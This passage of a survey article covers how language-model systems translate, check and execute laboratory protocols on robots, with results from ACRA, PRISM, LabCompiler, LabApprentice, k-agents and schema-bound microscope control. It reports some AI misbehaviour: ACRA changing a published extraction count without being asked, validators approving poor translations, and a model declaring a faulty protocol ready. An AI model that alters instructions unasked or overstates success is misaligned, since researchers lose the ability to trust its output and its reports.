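In the next stage, ACRA fills in missing information. It looks up molecular weights in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and boiling points in a table of solvents. It also has a small collection of notes explaining what chemists leave unsaid, which the researchers started by annotating five procedures in detail. If a passage is still unclear, ACRA can send a question to a chemist and store the answer for later. When the model writes the XDL, its input also includes the five most similar procedures ACRA has already translated.

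The draft then goes through a parser, a critic and a simulation, as in the methanol example. The parser catches syntax errors, ill-defined units, and missing hardware or reagents. Pagel and colleagues modified the parser to report all the syntax errors in a file at once, so the model can fix them in one revision. The critic, which is also GPT-4o, lists steps that are missing or out of order. Finally, the software maps the file onto the robot's hardware graph and simulates each step, which reveals invalid settings, such as a temperature outside the heater's range.

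In a test on 150 randomly chosen procedures, with up to six attempts each, 149 (99.33 per cent) ended as valid XDL and 142 (94.67 per cent) passed all three checks. Seven procedures had correct syntax but a fault that the critic or the simulation found. The 142 that passed may still contain errors, because the critic can overlook them. Pagel and colleagues acknowledge that the checks do not guarantee a complete or accurate procedure.

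They also measured how much the stored knowledge helped, by translating 75 procedures under each of four conditions:

| Information available to the model | Passed all checks |
|---|---|
| Stored translations, explanations and chemical data | 93.3% |
| The same, but with the store of translations empty at the start | 90.7% |
| Explanations and chemical data only | 89.3% |
| None of these | 85.3% |

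The best and worst conditions differed by six procedures out of 75, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. At least 98.7 per cent of the files were valid XDL in every condition, so the extra information improved the content of the translations more than their grammar. It also prevented some errors that the checks missed. Without it, the model's translation of one procedure passed every check but specified heating a methanol solution well above the temperature needed for reflux.

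### Letting ordinary code write the commands

A model does not have to write the robot's commands itself. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025; journal version June 2026) describes a system for the Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that prepares samples in arrays of vials. Several copies of GPT-4o or o3-mini, another OpenAI model, divide up the planning, and four short Python functions do arithmetic such as converting a weight into a volume. Together they produce a list of steps in a simple fixed format. Ordinary code then converts the list into the long XML file that the robot needs, and it did this without error. Having a model write the file would cost more and risk a mistake in every line.

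*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of labour on a platform that works with well plates. One model, the parser agent, turns the written protocol into a structured list and separates the steps for the robot from those for a person. A fixed set of rules then expands the list into commands. "Wash four times" becomes 34 commands, including the changes of pipette tip. The researchers compared this with having GPT-5 write the commands directly, on 30 protocols for ELISA, a common test for proteins. The rules were more accurate and faster. Most of GPT-5's errors were in tips, coordinates and the order of steps, all of which the rules set in advance. With the rules, almost all the remaining errors came from the parser agent's reading of the text.

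By contrast, Hsu and colleagues consider simple rules insufficient for working out the sequence of actions when several robots work together. "Seal the plate" may mean fetching the plate, opening a device, moving an arm and turning the plate round, and the right sequence depends on what the other robots are doing. Their system, PRISM, therefore has a model write the sequence and then tests it in simulation.

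The disagreement is partly about equipment. Choi and colleagues' platform has fixed positions and known routes between them, so its designers could write the rules once. They would need new rules for cell culture or centrifuges. Rules are the safer choice wherever somebody can write them, because they produce the same commands every time and people can inspect them.

### A language model as the checker

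Ordinary software can test syntax and ranges, but noticing that a draft has left out a sentence of the written protocol takes some understanding of language. ACRA, AutoLabs and Choi and colleagues' system therefore all use a language model as one of their checkers. The evidence on how well this works is mixed.

AutoLabs checks its draft procedures in two ways. In guided checks, the model answers one narrow question at a time, such as whether the draft uses the right array of vials or whether each step adds only one chemical. In unguided checks, it reviews the whole procedure and corrects the errors it finds, up to five times. According to R&D World, a trade publication, guided checks improved the procedure's steps more, while unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts but sometimes introduced inefficiencies, such as redundant additions of water.

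The choice of model made a bigger difference. Panapitiya and colleagues tried 20 configurations on five experiments, ranging from a set of calibration samples to a synthesis with two plates and six reaction times. Models with stronger reasoning cut errors in chemical amounts by over 85 per cent in complex tasks. The best configurations had F1 scores above 0.89 on the difficult syntheses. An F1 score of 1 means that the protocol contains every required step and no extra ones.

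Choi and colleagues used a separate model, the validator, to compare the written protocol with the structured list and the commands. They paired seven parser models with three validators and allowed three attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the validator, accuracy rose for all seven parsers. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, went from getting about 40 per cent of parameters right to getting between 70 and 80 per cent right. Accuracy hardly changed with GPT-5 or the open model Llama 4 Maverick as the validator.

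Choi and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 and Llama approving drafts too easily. That can't be the whole explanation, because both validators also rejected many drafts from the weaker parsers, and those drafts did not improve on later attempts. Their feedback must also have been of little use. Using a validator from a different company than the parser is not enough either, since GPT-5 failed to improve the Llama models' drafts. Only one of the three validators succeeded, so it is hard to say what makes a good one.

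Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the successful validator, seems to have approved poor translations. It passed about 40 per cent of the protocols from the smallest parser, GPT-4.1-nano, whose average accuracy after revision was only about 13 per cent. Even if every rejected protocol had scored zero, the approved ones would have averaged only about 33 per cent. The accuracy measure requires exact matches and penalises additions, so some of the differences it counted as errors may have been harmless. Still, a validator's approval is weaker evidence than a comparison with a correct answer.

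### Simulating the laboratory

A digital twin, a software copy of a laboratory, can find errors that are hard to see in text. PRISM's twin contains three-dimensional models of a pipetting robot, a robotic arm, a plate sealer, a peeler and other devices, in the same layout as the real ones. The controller sends the twin the same commands it would send the hardware. The simulation stops if two objects collide unexpectedly, if the arm reaches for a plate that isn't there, or if a position is out of reach. The simulation then outputs a description of the problem in English, which the model uses to revise the protocol.

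Hsu and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on a protocol for qPCR, which copies a stretch of DNA and measures the amount by fluorescence. GPT-5 wrote a workable sequence on the first attempt. The other five left out the steps that open the thermocycler (the machine that heats and cools the samples) and the plate reader before a plate is inserted. Their sequences looked reasonable, but the robot arm would have pushed the plate into a closed lid.

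The simulation's error messages helped every model. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed both lids after seeing one collision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the lid named in the message, then had to try again when the plate hit the other one. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, introduced new errors before it found a sequence that passed. That sequence omitted the step of peeling the seal off the plate before the reading. The arm can move a sealed plate, so the simulation reported no error, and a researcher had to point out the missing step.

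To test whether a model could do without the simulation, Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan in which two plates would be in the plate reader at the same time. When they asked it to review its own protocol, it found the conflict and moved the first plate to a transfer station, where it blocked the second plate, which needed the same station. After another review, the model fixed that problem too and reported that the protocol was ready, but the lids were still closed and some plates were turned the wrong way. The model had fixed the conflicts it could infer from the text but missed the problems that depended on the shape and state of the equipment. The test covered only one model and one scenario, and newer models might do better.

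On the real robots, PRISM's qPCR protocol gave a strong signal in the test wells and none above the baseline in the controls, and the values were in line with those from a manual experiment. The second assay, Cell Painting, stains parts of cells with fluorescent dyes so that a microscope can record their shape. All six models wrote a valid robot sequence for it on the first attempt, because it needs less coordination between devices. The researchers' laboratory had no plate washer or suitable microscope, so a biologist reviewed the steps instead of the team running them.

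*UniLabOS* (2025) describes a laboratory operating system whose digital twin tracks volumes through a simulated liquid-handling procedure and tests the robot's paths for collisions. PRISM does not simulate liquids, so it would not detect an overfilled well.

A check can also go out of date if the lab state changes after the simulation. The software in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* therefore checks commands twice. The agent first tries them on a copy of the digital twin in its current state. When the agent submits them for execution, the software tests them again against the live twin. In supervised runs, an operator must also approve the script, and the approval applies only to the exact version that passed.

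### Repairing the written protocol first

The checks described so far compare a draft with the written protocol, the language or the equipment. If the written protocol is wrong, a faithful translation will be wrong too. LabCompiler, the system that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for faults in the text before translating it. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identifies a suspicious passage and proposes the smallest change that would fix it. The system then checks that the change solves the problem and leaves the rest of the protocol alone. If it doesn't, the system sends it back, for up to 12 rounds. LabCompiler records each change and the evidence for it. It leaves a question open for a person when the available information can't settle it, and stops if an ambiguity prevents translation.

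Li and colleagues tested the repairs on 2,000 biology protocols, after planting one error in each. They also gave LabCompiler troubleshooting notes that it had compiled from 400 other faulty protocols and their corrections. Two language models graded the repairs, giving full marks for a complete correction and half marks for a partial one. Experts graded a sample to see whether they agreed with the models.

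| Planted error | Type identified, without notes | Type identified, with notes | Repair score, without notes | Repair score, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary step deleted | 80.0% | 93.8% | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Instruction made vague | 49.6% | 64.2% | 30.6 | 35.3 |
| Wrong reagent or setting | 78.8% | 85.6% | 54.0 | 63.9 |
| Two steps contradict each other | 59.2% | 66.8% | 64.0 | 72.4 |
| Average | 66.9% | 77.6% | 46.9 | 54.0 |

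Repair scores run from 0 to 100, and even with the notes the average was only a little above 50. The gap between detection and repair was largest for deleted steps. LabCompiler detected the missing step in almost 94 per cent of cases but usually could not restore it fully, presumably because the text no longer contained the details.

Most of LabCompiler's advantage over other models comes from the notes. Without them, its average repair score was 46.9, almost the same as the 46.8 scored by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 35.9 on its own, so even without the notes the method helped a weaker model catch up. Repeated checking helped most with contradictions between steps, which a checker can find by comparing two passages. It raised the repair score there by 10.4 points over a single pass, but by only 1.7 for deleted steps, because they leave nothing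 to compare.

The results were similar for errors that people had made. In 259 protocols by teams in iGEM, a student synthetic biology competition, LabCompiler with its notes identified 76.8 per cent of the errors and scored 55.5 for the repairs.

After the repair, LabCompiler translates the protocol in two stages. The first produces a Semantic Experiment Graph, which records each operation, its materials and settings, and the operations that must come before it. In the second, fixed rules convert this into a Canonical Action Graph, which uses only 26 types of action, such as liquid transfer, incubation and centrifugation. Neither graph specifies a particular device. If the protocol omits a setting, LabCompiler leaves it out of both graphs instead of supplying a default value. When Li and colleagues skipped the first graph and had the model write the actions directly, the result depended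 more on the protocol's wording. The consistency score for the relations between steps across reworded versions fell from 98.2 to 83.2 out of 100.

Turning the graphs into commands for real devices was harder. LabCompiler chose the right device, or correctly left the work to a person, in 74.7 per cent of cases. Its code passed the device checks for 63.3 per cent of the work meant for machines, compared with 50.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5, the best of the models tested without LabCompiler. It scored 53.8 out of 100 for how well its code preserved the intended experiment. These figures are much lower than ACRA's 94.67 per cent, but ACRA wrote chemistry procedures for a robot and had examples of the robot's language, while LabCompiler had to handle 45 devices.

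Li and colleagues have not yet tried LabCompiler in a physical experiment. For most of the 45 devices, it can check the generated code by simulating it, but for eight, including the centrifuges and the plate sealers, it only compares the command with a list of permitted settings.

### Which check catches which error

The systems use different names for their checks, but the errors fall into a few groups.

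| Error | Example | What can catch it | When it gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A step name that the language doesn't have | Parser | Rarely |
| Units | "65 deg" | Parser | The unit is valid but the number is wrong |
| Missing hardware | A heating step on a platform without a heater | Comparison with the hardware graph | The graph doesn't match the bench |
| Overfilled vessel | 35 mL and 25 mL into a 50 mL flask | Volume tracking across steps | The real volumes differ from the commanded ones |
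| Impossible movement | A plate pushed into a closed device | Digital twin with the shapes of the equipment | The twin doesn't match the room |
| Omitted step | No cooling before filtration | Critic that compares the draft with the text | The written protocol omits the step too |
| Wrong chemistry | Incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | Repair of the text, or review by a scientist | Often |

Ordinary software can find the errors near the top, and sometimes fix them, because they have definite answers. The code checker in *BioMARS* (2025), a robotic system for biology, corrects mismatched parameters, keeps values within permitted ranges and deletes unnecessary instructions. Omitted steps can belong to several groups. A simulation of the robots will find an omission that leaves a lid closed, but only somebody who knows what the plate reader needs will notice one that leaves a seal on a plate.

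### What passes every check

The incubation error in the last row is one of Li and colleagues' examples of a planted fault. If a written protocol contains it, the translated step has correct syntax and a proper unit. One of the incubators on LabCompiler's list accepts temperatures from 4 to 50 °C, so the step would also pass a range check. A critic that compares the code with the text would find that they agree. The code is valid but the experiment won't work, and LabCompiler can prevent this only if the repair stage recognises that the temperature is wrong.

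A protocol can also pass because the model has replaced a vague instruction with a definite one. Alampara and colleagues give "heat gently" as an example of wording that software has to turn into a precise and safe operation. ACRA made several such substitutions when Pagel and colleagues used it to prepare six syntheses, four on a Chemputer and two on an Opentrons robot. For a dropwise addition, it set the transfer time to 10 minutes. The platform could not control pH, so where a chemist would have added acid or base until the mixture reached a certain pH, ACRA estimated a volume and flagged the step as one it could not carry out exactly. A German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of an oil bath, which the Chemputer cannot do, so ACRA lowered the temperature from 65 to 50 °C.

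Five of the six syntheses gave the intended product, and Pagel and colleagues conclude that ACRA's guesses are chemically reasonable in most cases. Five successes are weak evidence for this, because many reactions tolerate a faster addition or a slightly different pH. Some, such as Leonov and colleagues' thioether oxidation, overheat if the addition is too fast, and none of ACRA's checks would distinguish these reactions from the tolerant ones.

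The sixth synthesis, of a protected form of glucose, came from a research article that specified 30 extractions with 20 mL of ethyl acetate. ACRA changed the number to three, based on the rest of the paper and on earlier translations. Thirty was probably a misprint, but nobody had asked for the correction, and a system that changes numbers without asking could also change an unusual number that was right. The translated procedure passed the checks and the robot ran it, but none of the starting material reacted. To find out whether the correction had caused the failure, a chemist repeated the synthesis with different equipment, following the published text closely. It still did not work without substantial changes, so Pagel and colleagues classed the published procedure as not reproducible.

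## How a model runs an experiment one step at a time

In interpreted automation, most of the protocol doesn't exist when the run starts, so pre-run checks can't test it. Instead, the harness has to check each step when the model requests it.

### One turn of the loop

In each turn, the harness sends the model the goal, descriptions of the permitted tools, and a history that ends with the latest reading. The model returns a tool call or a short script, which the harness checks before the instrument carries it out.

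In *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, Kitchin (2025) works through a turn on Claude-Light, a small instrument that students and researchers can control over the internet. (Its name is unrelated to Anthropic's Claude models.) The instrument has a light sensor and a lamp with red, green and blue channels, each adjustable from 0 to 1. A measurement takes a second or two.

Kitchin asked a model from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the intensity at 515 nanometres, which is green light, with the green channel at 0.5. Along with the question, the harness sent a description of one function and its three inputs. In simplified form, the model returned:

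```
{"name": "CLRGB", "arguments": {"G": 0.5}}
```

Kitchin's program looked up the name in a list of permitted functions, ran the matching one and sent back the numbers 1814, 32338 and 787 without labels. The function's documentation implied their order, and the model correctly answered 32,338. Kitchin got 32,322 from a single line of ordinary code. The two results differ because of measurement noise.

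This harness checks very little. The function's description requires each input to be a number but sets no range, and all three inputs are optional. Kitchin recommends adding validators, code that rejects missing or malformed inputs. They matter more on equipment that a bad command could damage. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, reviews several laboratory agents and finds the same loop in most of them, sometimes with safety checks and a scheduler in the harness. The loop usually ends when the model reports that the task is done or reaches a maximum number of turns.

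### Several turns at a hot plate

In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 work at a real bench with a robotic arm. Their hot plate has a knob and a display but no computer interface, so the arm turns the knob and a camera is pointed at the display. In one run, the model had to heat a beaker at 40 °C for five minutes, switch the plate off and weigh the beaker again.

To set the temperature, the model first takes a camera image and reads the display. In the next turn, it runs a short program that makes the arm turn the knob. Before the arm moves, separate software called the motion server checks the request. It refuses any motion that would move a joint past its limits or faster than 30 degrees per second, or that starts while the arm is still moving. The model then takes another image, compares the new setting with 40 °C and decides whether to turn the knob again.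 Over the whole run, it used the knob-turning program in eight calls.

When the model concludes that a step has succeeded, it logs that claim before checking the instrument. It then logs the reading and whether the claim was right. If the experiment fails, a person can search the log for the first step where the model's claim didn't match the state of the lab.

The loop is only useful if the readings change what the model does next. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on a study in which chemistry agents ignored evidence from their own experiments. In Xu and colleagues' runs, however, the model did use its readings. While dividing water between two dishes, it saw from the balance that about 0.8 g still arrived after it stopped pouring. It wrote a rule to stop that much earlier, and in the next run it filled each dish correctly with a single pour.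 These findings may be compatible, because a balance reading that misses a target is easier to act on than evidence against a chemical explanation.

### One call or a whole script

The model can also write a script instead of making a single tool call. Kitchin asked for a program to measure the green light from Claude-Light at five settings and plot the results. When he first asked for code, the model invented functions called `set_green` and `measure_output`, because it had learned nothing about the instrument's library, which Kitchin wrote after the model's training. Once the prompt included a two-line example of how to use the library, the model wrote a correct script. In outline, it was:

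```
for each setting in 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1:
    measure the green light
plot light against setting
```

With function calling, the model could have requested one measurement at a time and reacted to each result. For example, daylight and office lamps sometimes overload Claude-Light's sensor. A model that received an implausible reading could repeat the measurement. The script makes all five measurements without calling the model, so it would plot a bad reading with the others.

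The script is a small compiled protocol, so someone has to check it before it runs. With function calling, people can inspect the permitted functions once, in advance. A generated script can do anything Python can, so Kitchin recommends reading each one before running it, but acknowledges that this is impractical for hundreds of scripts.

Laboratories use both designs. Yanguas-Gil describes an agent that runs whatever Python code the model writes to control an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine tip. An agent for a thin-film reactor can only fill in a structured request, which ordinary software then translates into commands.

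### Coscientist and ChemCrow

The two best-known early laboratory agents, Coscientist (2023) and ChemCrow (2024), are usually treated as examples of interpreted automation. Both are now mainly of historical interest. Whether the label fits them depends partly on how much each sent to the hardware at once.

Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues built on GPT-4, had four commands: search the web, run Python code, search technical documentation and run an experiment. As Yanguas-Gil describes it, software without a language model carried out each command and returned the result to GPT-4, which then decided what to do next. But a single experiment command could contain code for a whole procedure. In one demonstration, GPT-4 wrote a complete Python protocol for a pipetting robot to set up two coupling reactions, which join two molecules. GPT-4 used the wrong name for a heater-shaker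 function, looked up the right one in the documentation and corrected the script, which then ran. The feedback helped GPT-4 repair the program, but GPT-4 did not choose each transfer as the robot made it.

ChemCrow, by Bran, Cox and colleagues, gave a language model 18 chemistry tools. Xu and colleagues say it planned and ran four syntheses on a cloud-connected platform, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that experts had designed the workflow. ChemCrow submitted a full synthesis procedure, and if the platform rejected it, for instance because there was too little solvent, the model revised and resubmitted it. ACRA drafts and corrects its XDL files before the run in much the same way.

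Coscientist fits Alampara and colleagues' definition of interpreted automation only if a "step" can be an entire script. It responded to results between scripts, while each script ran as a compiled protocol. ChemCrow's syntheses were closer to compiled automation because most of the feedback came before the robot started.

### The 607 protocols

The amount an agent sends at once also matters for the results of a July 2026 study, *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory*, in which Guo, Sun and colleagues let agents call the workstations of an automated laboratory as skills. Experts judged only 24.9 per cent of the 607 protocols that the agents dispatched, or about 151, to be executable. Xu and colleagues cite the study to support their remark that agents planning such work struggle to respect constraints on vessels, volumes and safety.

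The experts judged protocols, not tool calls, which suggests that the agents had sent whole procedures to the workstations. If so, any wrong vessel or impossible volume was already in the protocol when they sent it, before a reading could have revealed the error. The result is then better evidence of how well the agents wrote protocols than of how well they chose a next step from feedback. It is hard to compare with ACRA's much better pass rate, because ACRA started from published procedures, and software, not experts, judged its translations.

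### Dividing a procedure into stages

In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe k-agents, a system whose steps are each larger than a single command but smaller than a whole procedure. It runs experiments on a quantum processor made of superconducting circuits. Microwave pulses control the processor's qubits, or units of information, and each qubit needs pulses of the right frequency, strength and duration. These values drift, so researchers have to recalibrate them regularly, which involves running a measurement, looking at a plot and deciding what to measure next.

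A person writes the procedure in ordinary English. A language model, the execution agent, divides it into stages, each with one instruction and a rule for choosing the next stage. The result might look like this (the example and its numbers are illustrative):

```
stage 1: search for the qubit's frequency, 4.8 to 5.2 GHz
    clear peak:     go to stage 2 with that frequency
    no clear peak:  repeat stage 1 over a wider range

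stage 2: calibrate the pulse strength
    good fit:       finish
    poor fit:       return to stage 1
```

At each stage, the system turns the instruction into code. Researchers have already written Python code for each type of experiment, with notes on what it does and what settings it needs, and the system creates a translation agent for each type. It compares the instruction with the agents' descriptions and activates only the relevant agents. These propose code, and the execution agent picks the most suitable proposal. In a test with 17 translation agents and 80 instructions covering eight experiments, this method chose the right experiment more often than a standard method that puts the experiment descriptions in a single prompt.

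After the measurement, an inspection agent looks at the plot and writes a short report. Researchers can give it written criteria and example plots. Cao and colleagues found that the examples made the agent significantly more accurate at judging whether an experiment had succeeded. Combining its report with one based on conventional curve fitting also helped in some cases. The execution agent then applies the rule for that stage to the report and passes on any new values, such as a measured frequency.

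The rules are in English, so a model decides what counts as a clear peak, just as it decides what counts as purple in the interpreted titration. But the possible next stages are fixed before the first measurement, which leaves the model much less freedom than in an open-ended loop.

The system worked on its own for hours. It prepared an entangled state of several qubits, in which their measurement results are linked. Cao and colleagues report that it performed as well as human experts.

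One reason for using stages was to limit the history the model has to process. Cao and colleagues point out that earlier agents kept the whole conversation and descriptions of all their tools in a single prompt, and that models do worse as their input gets longer. They cite a test in which agents' success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Agents are no longer generally limited to such short tasks. In the longest of Xu and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5.5 worked for more than three and a half hours, not counting waits for the operator, issued well over a hundred commands, and met all eight criteria for making and measuring a conductive gel.

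Long experiments eventually fill the space available for a model's input. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* describes an agent called Albert that keeps recent tool calls, observations and reasoning in full. When these records approach the limit, a separate part of the system condenses the older ones into a technical summary. This lets the run continue for many more turns, but the model may lose details that the summary leaves out, such as an odd reading that only becomes important later.

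### Putting limits on each call

dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, concentrate on what the harness checks. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way of offering tools to language models, so that one set of tools works with many models. ("Protocol" here has its computing meaning of an agreed format for messages.) It does not determine whether a request makes physical sense. dos Reis and Dravid found that models readily write well-formed calls with impossible values, such as a negative exposure time.

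Their software, for electron microscopes, offers the model 30 tools. Each has a schema, which lists the permitted inputs with their types, units and ranges:

| Setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Tilt of the specimen stage | −80° to 80° |
| Exposure time | 0.001 to 60 seconds |
| Time the beam spends at each point | 0.5 to 10,000 microseconds |

The software checks every call against its schema before passing it on. In one test, dos Reis and Dravid instructed an agent to tilt the stage to 95 degrees, and the model requested that angle. The software rejected the call with a message that the angle must be 80 or less. The agent reported this to the operator and suggested an angle within the limit.

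A test outside the laboratory suggests that writing the same limits into the model's instructions, though easier, would not be enough. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes a team of robots that includes a ground rover, and compares ways of enforcing the team's rules. With the rules only in the model's prompt, the system blocked none of eight planted faults. One fault was a corrupted coordinate, which a model might replace with a position guessed from the surrounding text, sending the rover there. When ordinary software enforced the rules, it blocked all eight faults and no valid steps.

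dos Reis and Dravid also give the model six written procedures, which they call skills, so that it doesn't have to work out a routine task each time. The one for identifying elements by how much energy electrons lose in the specimen has five steps: confirm that the microscope supports the method, read its current state, take a reference spectrum, take the main spectrum and identify the elements. The model still makes the individual calls, and the software checks each against its schema.

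Some analyses, such as tracking changes in a live image, need to run for a long time. The model starts the analysis with one tool call, checks on it with others, and stops it when it has the result. The model can adjust the microscope while the analysis runs.

dos Reis and Dravid tested all of this on a simulated microscope. The 120 tests of the ordinary software all passed. In another 15 tests, a language model had to select tools, fill in their inputs and put them in the right order. Qwen2.5, a small open model that runs on a laboratory's own computer, passed between 12 and 15 of these from one run to the next. In a single run each, five small open models, including Qwen2.5, passed all 15.

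Qwen2.5's failures occurred because it put steps in the wrong order. A schema that checks single calls cannot detect this, because each call is valid on its own. It also cannot detect that a permitted exposure would destroy a delicate specimen. dos Reis and Dravid therefore describe their method as "bounded execution", not safety, and expect laboratories to keep their hardware interlocks and human approval for risky operations.

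### Choosing the right call in atomic layer deposition

A call can also be well formed, within its limits and in the right place, but produce the wrong material. Yanguas-Gil's August 2026 review describes how he and his colleagues measured this with atomic layer deposition, a method of growing very thin films. A reactor exposes a surface to one gas, flushes the gas out, exposes the surface to a second gas and flushes again. Each cycle adds a little material, and the operator chooses the gases, the number of cycles and the length of each exposure.

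In the first set of tests, each task called for a single request to the reactor. The model received the reactor's configuration and had to return the right gas channels and number of cycles. Some tasks named the gases, as in "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water", where TMA is a compound of aluminium. Others named only the film, as in "Grow ten cycles of alumina". For these, the model had to know that TMA and water produce alumina (aluminium oxide) and then find both in the reactor. A score of 1 is perfect:

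| Model | Gases named | Only the film named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Most of these models could translate an explicit instruction into a correct call every time. They made more mistakes when they had to work out the chemistry, especially for processes that are rare in the literature or counterintuitive, such as growing a pure metal with a gas that normally produces an oxide. A schema would not catch these mistakes, because a call with the wrong gas channel still names a valid one. The newest of these models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

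*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, which similarly found that models that did well on questions about a field were not reliably good at designing, running and analysing experiments in it.

The single-call tests cover one turn of the loop, with no feedback. Yanguas-Gil also tested agents over many turns, using a simulated reactor with noisy measurements. The agent had to find the shortest exposures that still gave the full growth per cycle. He used five processes and ran each test ten times. The agent almost always reported success, and the growth per cycle was close to the maximum, but exposure times varied considerably between runs, even from the same starting point.

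The task probably explains part of this variation. Once the gas has reacted with the whole surface, a longer exposure adds no more material, so the agent can't tell from the growth measurement alone that it is wasting gas. To find the shortest exposure, it has to keep trying shorter ones until the growth drops, and some runs may have stopped too soon.

### How large a step should be

The agent in these simulated runs often requested several film growths in one turn, so it did not react to each result separately. The systems described here differ widely in how much the model sends before it receives anything back:

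| System | What the model sends at once | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Light with function calling | One lamp setting | Three light readings |
| Microscope software of dos Reis and Dravid | One operation, such as a tilt | A result or an error |
| k-agents | One type of measurement | A report on the plot |
| Reactor tests of Yanguas-Gil | One or more film growths | Growth per cycle |
| LabApprentice | A short program, such as pouring to a target weight | Balance readings and camera images |
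| Coscientist | A script for a whole procedure | Results or an error message |
| ChemCrow | A full synthesis procedure | Faults found by the platform |

Smaller steps give the model more chances to react, but they also require more model calls and a longer history, which add delay and cost. Some events are too fast for a language model even with small steps. For example, an arm pouring water into a dish has to stop at the right moment, so the pouring program in Xu and colleagues' system reads the balance continuously and stops the pour itself. The model only sets the target and checks the result.

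Larger steps are easier to check in advance. The agent in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* sends command blocks that each cover one part of a protocol, such as a dilution series. Simulating a whole block before it runs shows whether its operations work together. A harness that receives one transfer at a time can only check that transfer against the lab state so far, and might approve nine transfers before the tenth turns out not to fit in the plate. Once a block has started, though, the robots respond only to events that somebody has written a rule for.

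A model can vary the size of its steps during a run. If it is titrating a sample of roughly known concentration, it could send the first ten additions as a single block, because none of them will reach the endpoint. Near the endpoint, where it could overshoot, it should add one portion at a time and wait for the colour reading after each.

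## Finding and recovering from errors during the run

Pre-run checks compare a protocol with a description of the laboratory, so they can't predict that a pump will clog two hours into the run. Even a check of the real bench has limits. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a webcam and software that compare the layout of a pipetting robot's deck with the one the protocol requires. While staff prepared a routine test, the software gave the right status for 95.8 per cent of 406 observations of deck slots. But it cannot measure volumes or detect a single missing tip, and it does not monitor the pipetting.

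### Faults that begin on the bench

A fixed program and a model in the loop respond differently to faults that appear during a run:

| Fault | What a fixed program does | What a model in the loop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clogged pump | Stops if the pump reports an error, otherwise continues with too little liquid | Compare a balance reading with the expected weight, then flush the line or use another pump |
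| Missed pipette tip | Continues, unless the robot has a tip sensor | See the bare pipette in a camera image and pick up a tip |
| Slow reaction | Moves on when the time is up | See from a measurement that starting material remains, and wait longer |
| Contaminated well | Continues | Suspect the well because its result doesn't fit the controls, and repeat the test in a clean one |
| Device that wrongly reports success | Continues | Compare the report with a second, independent sensor |

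The middle column describes a program that has no handler for the fault. Whoever writes the program can add a handler for any fault they foresee, and a fixed rule can cover some events that chemists judge by eye. *Closed-Loop* (2025) presents HeinSight 4.0, computer vision software that tracks solids, liquids, cloudiness and colour in a vessel. A laboratory can use it to keep adding solvent until a solid dissolves, however long that takes.

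Neither approach can respond to a fault that no sensor registers. The OT-2 pipetting robot has no pressure or liquid-level sensor and reports only software errors (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). It can therefore carry out every step of a transfer without a tip and report no problem. Hamilton's robots record the pressure in each pipetting channel and compare it with the curve expected for that liquid, and Tecan's have similar monitoring, but these machines cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000. Even a pressure sensor would miss a contaminated well, because the volumes are normal. The first sign of contamination may be a signal in a control well that should be blank.

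### What recovery involves

Suppose a balance shows that a pump has delivered too little liquid. To recover, the system has to notice the shortfall, diagnose the cause, decide whether it may repeat the step, and act. The diagnosis matters because pumping again would raise the pressure if the tube is blocked, or push air into the flask if the bottle is empty.

A language model can try to find and recover from faults, even ones that nobody foresaw. This helps only if the fault shows up in a sensor reading, the model interprets that reading correctly, and the damage can still be undone.

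### Noticing a fault with a camera

Setty and colleagues added a webcam to an OT-2 to detect failed transfers. For each well, their software compares four images of the pipette tip, from drawing up the liquid to lifting away after dispensing, with images of normal transfers. A simple statistical model picks out unusual sequences and passes them to Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause the robot. In a second mode, Claude examines every well after the first six, which serve as a reference. The researchers planted one fault in each run and repeated each test five times:

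| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught when Claude sees only unusual wells | Caught when Claude sees every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Part of the liquid left in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Part of the liquid left in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Part of the liquid left in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

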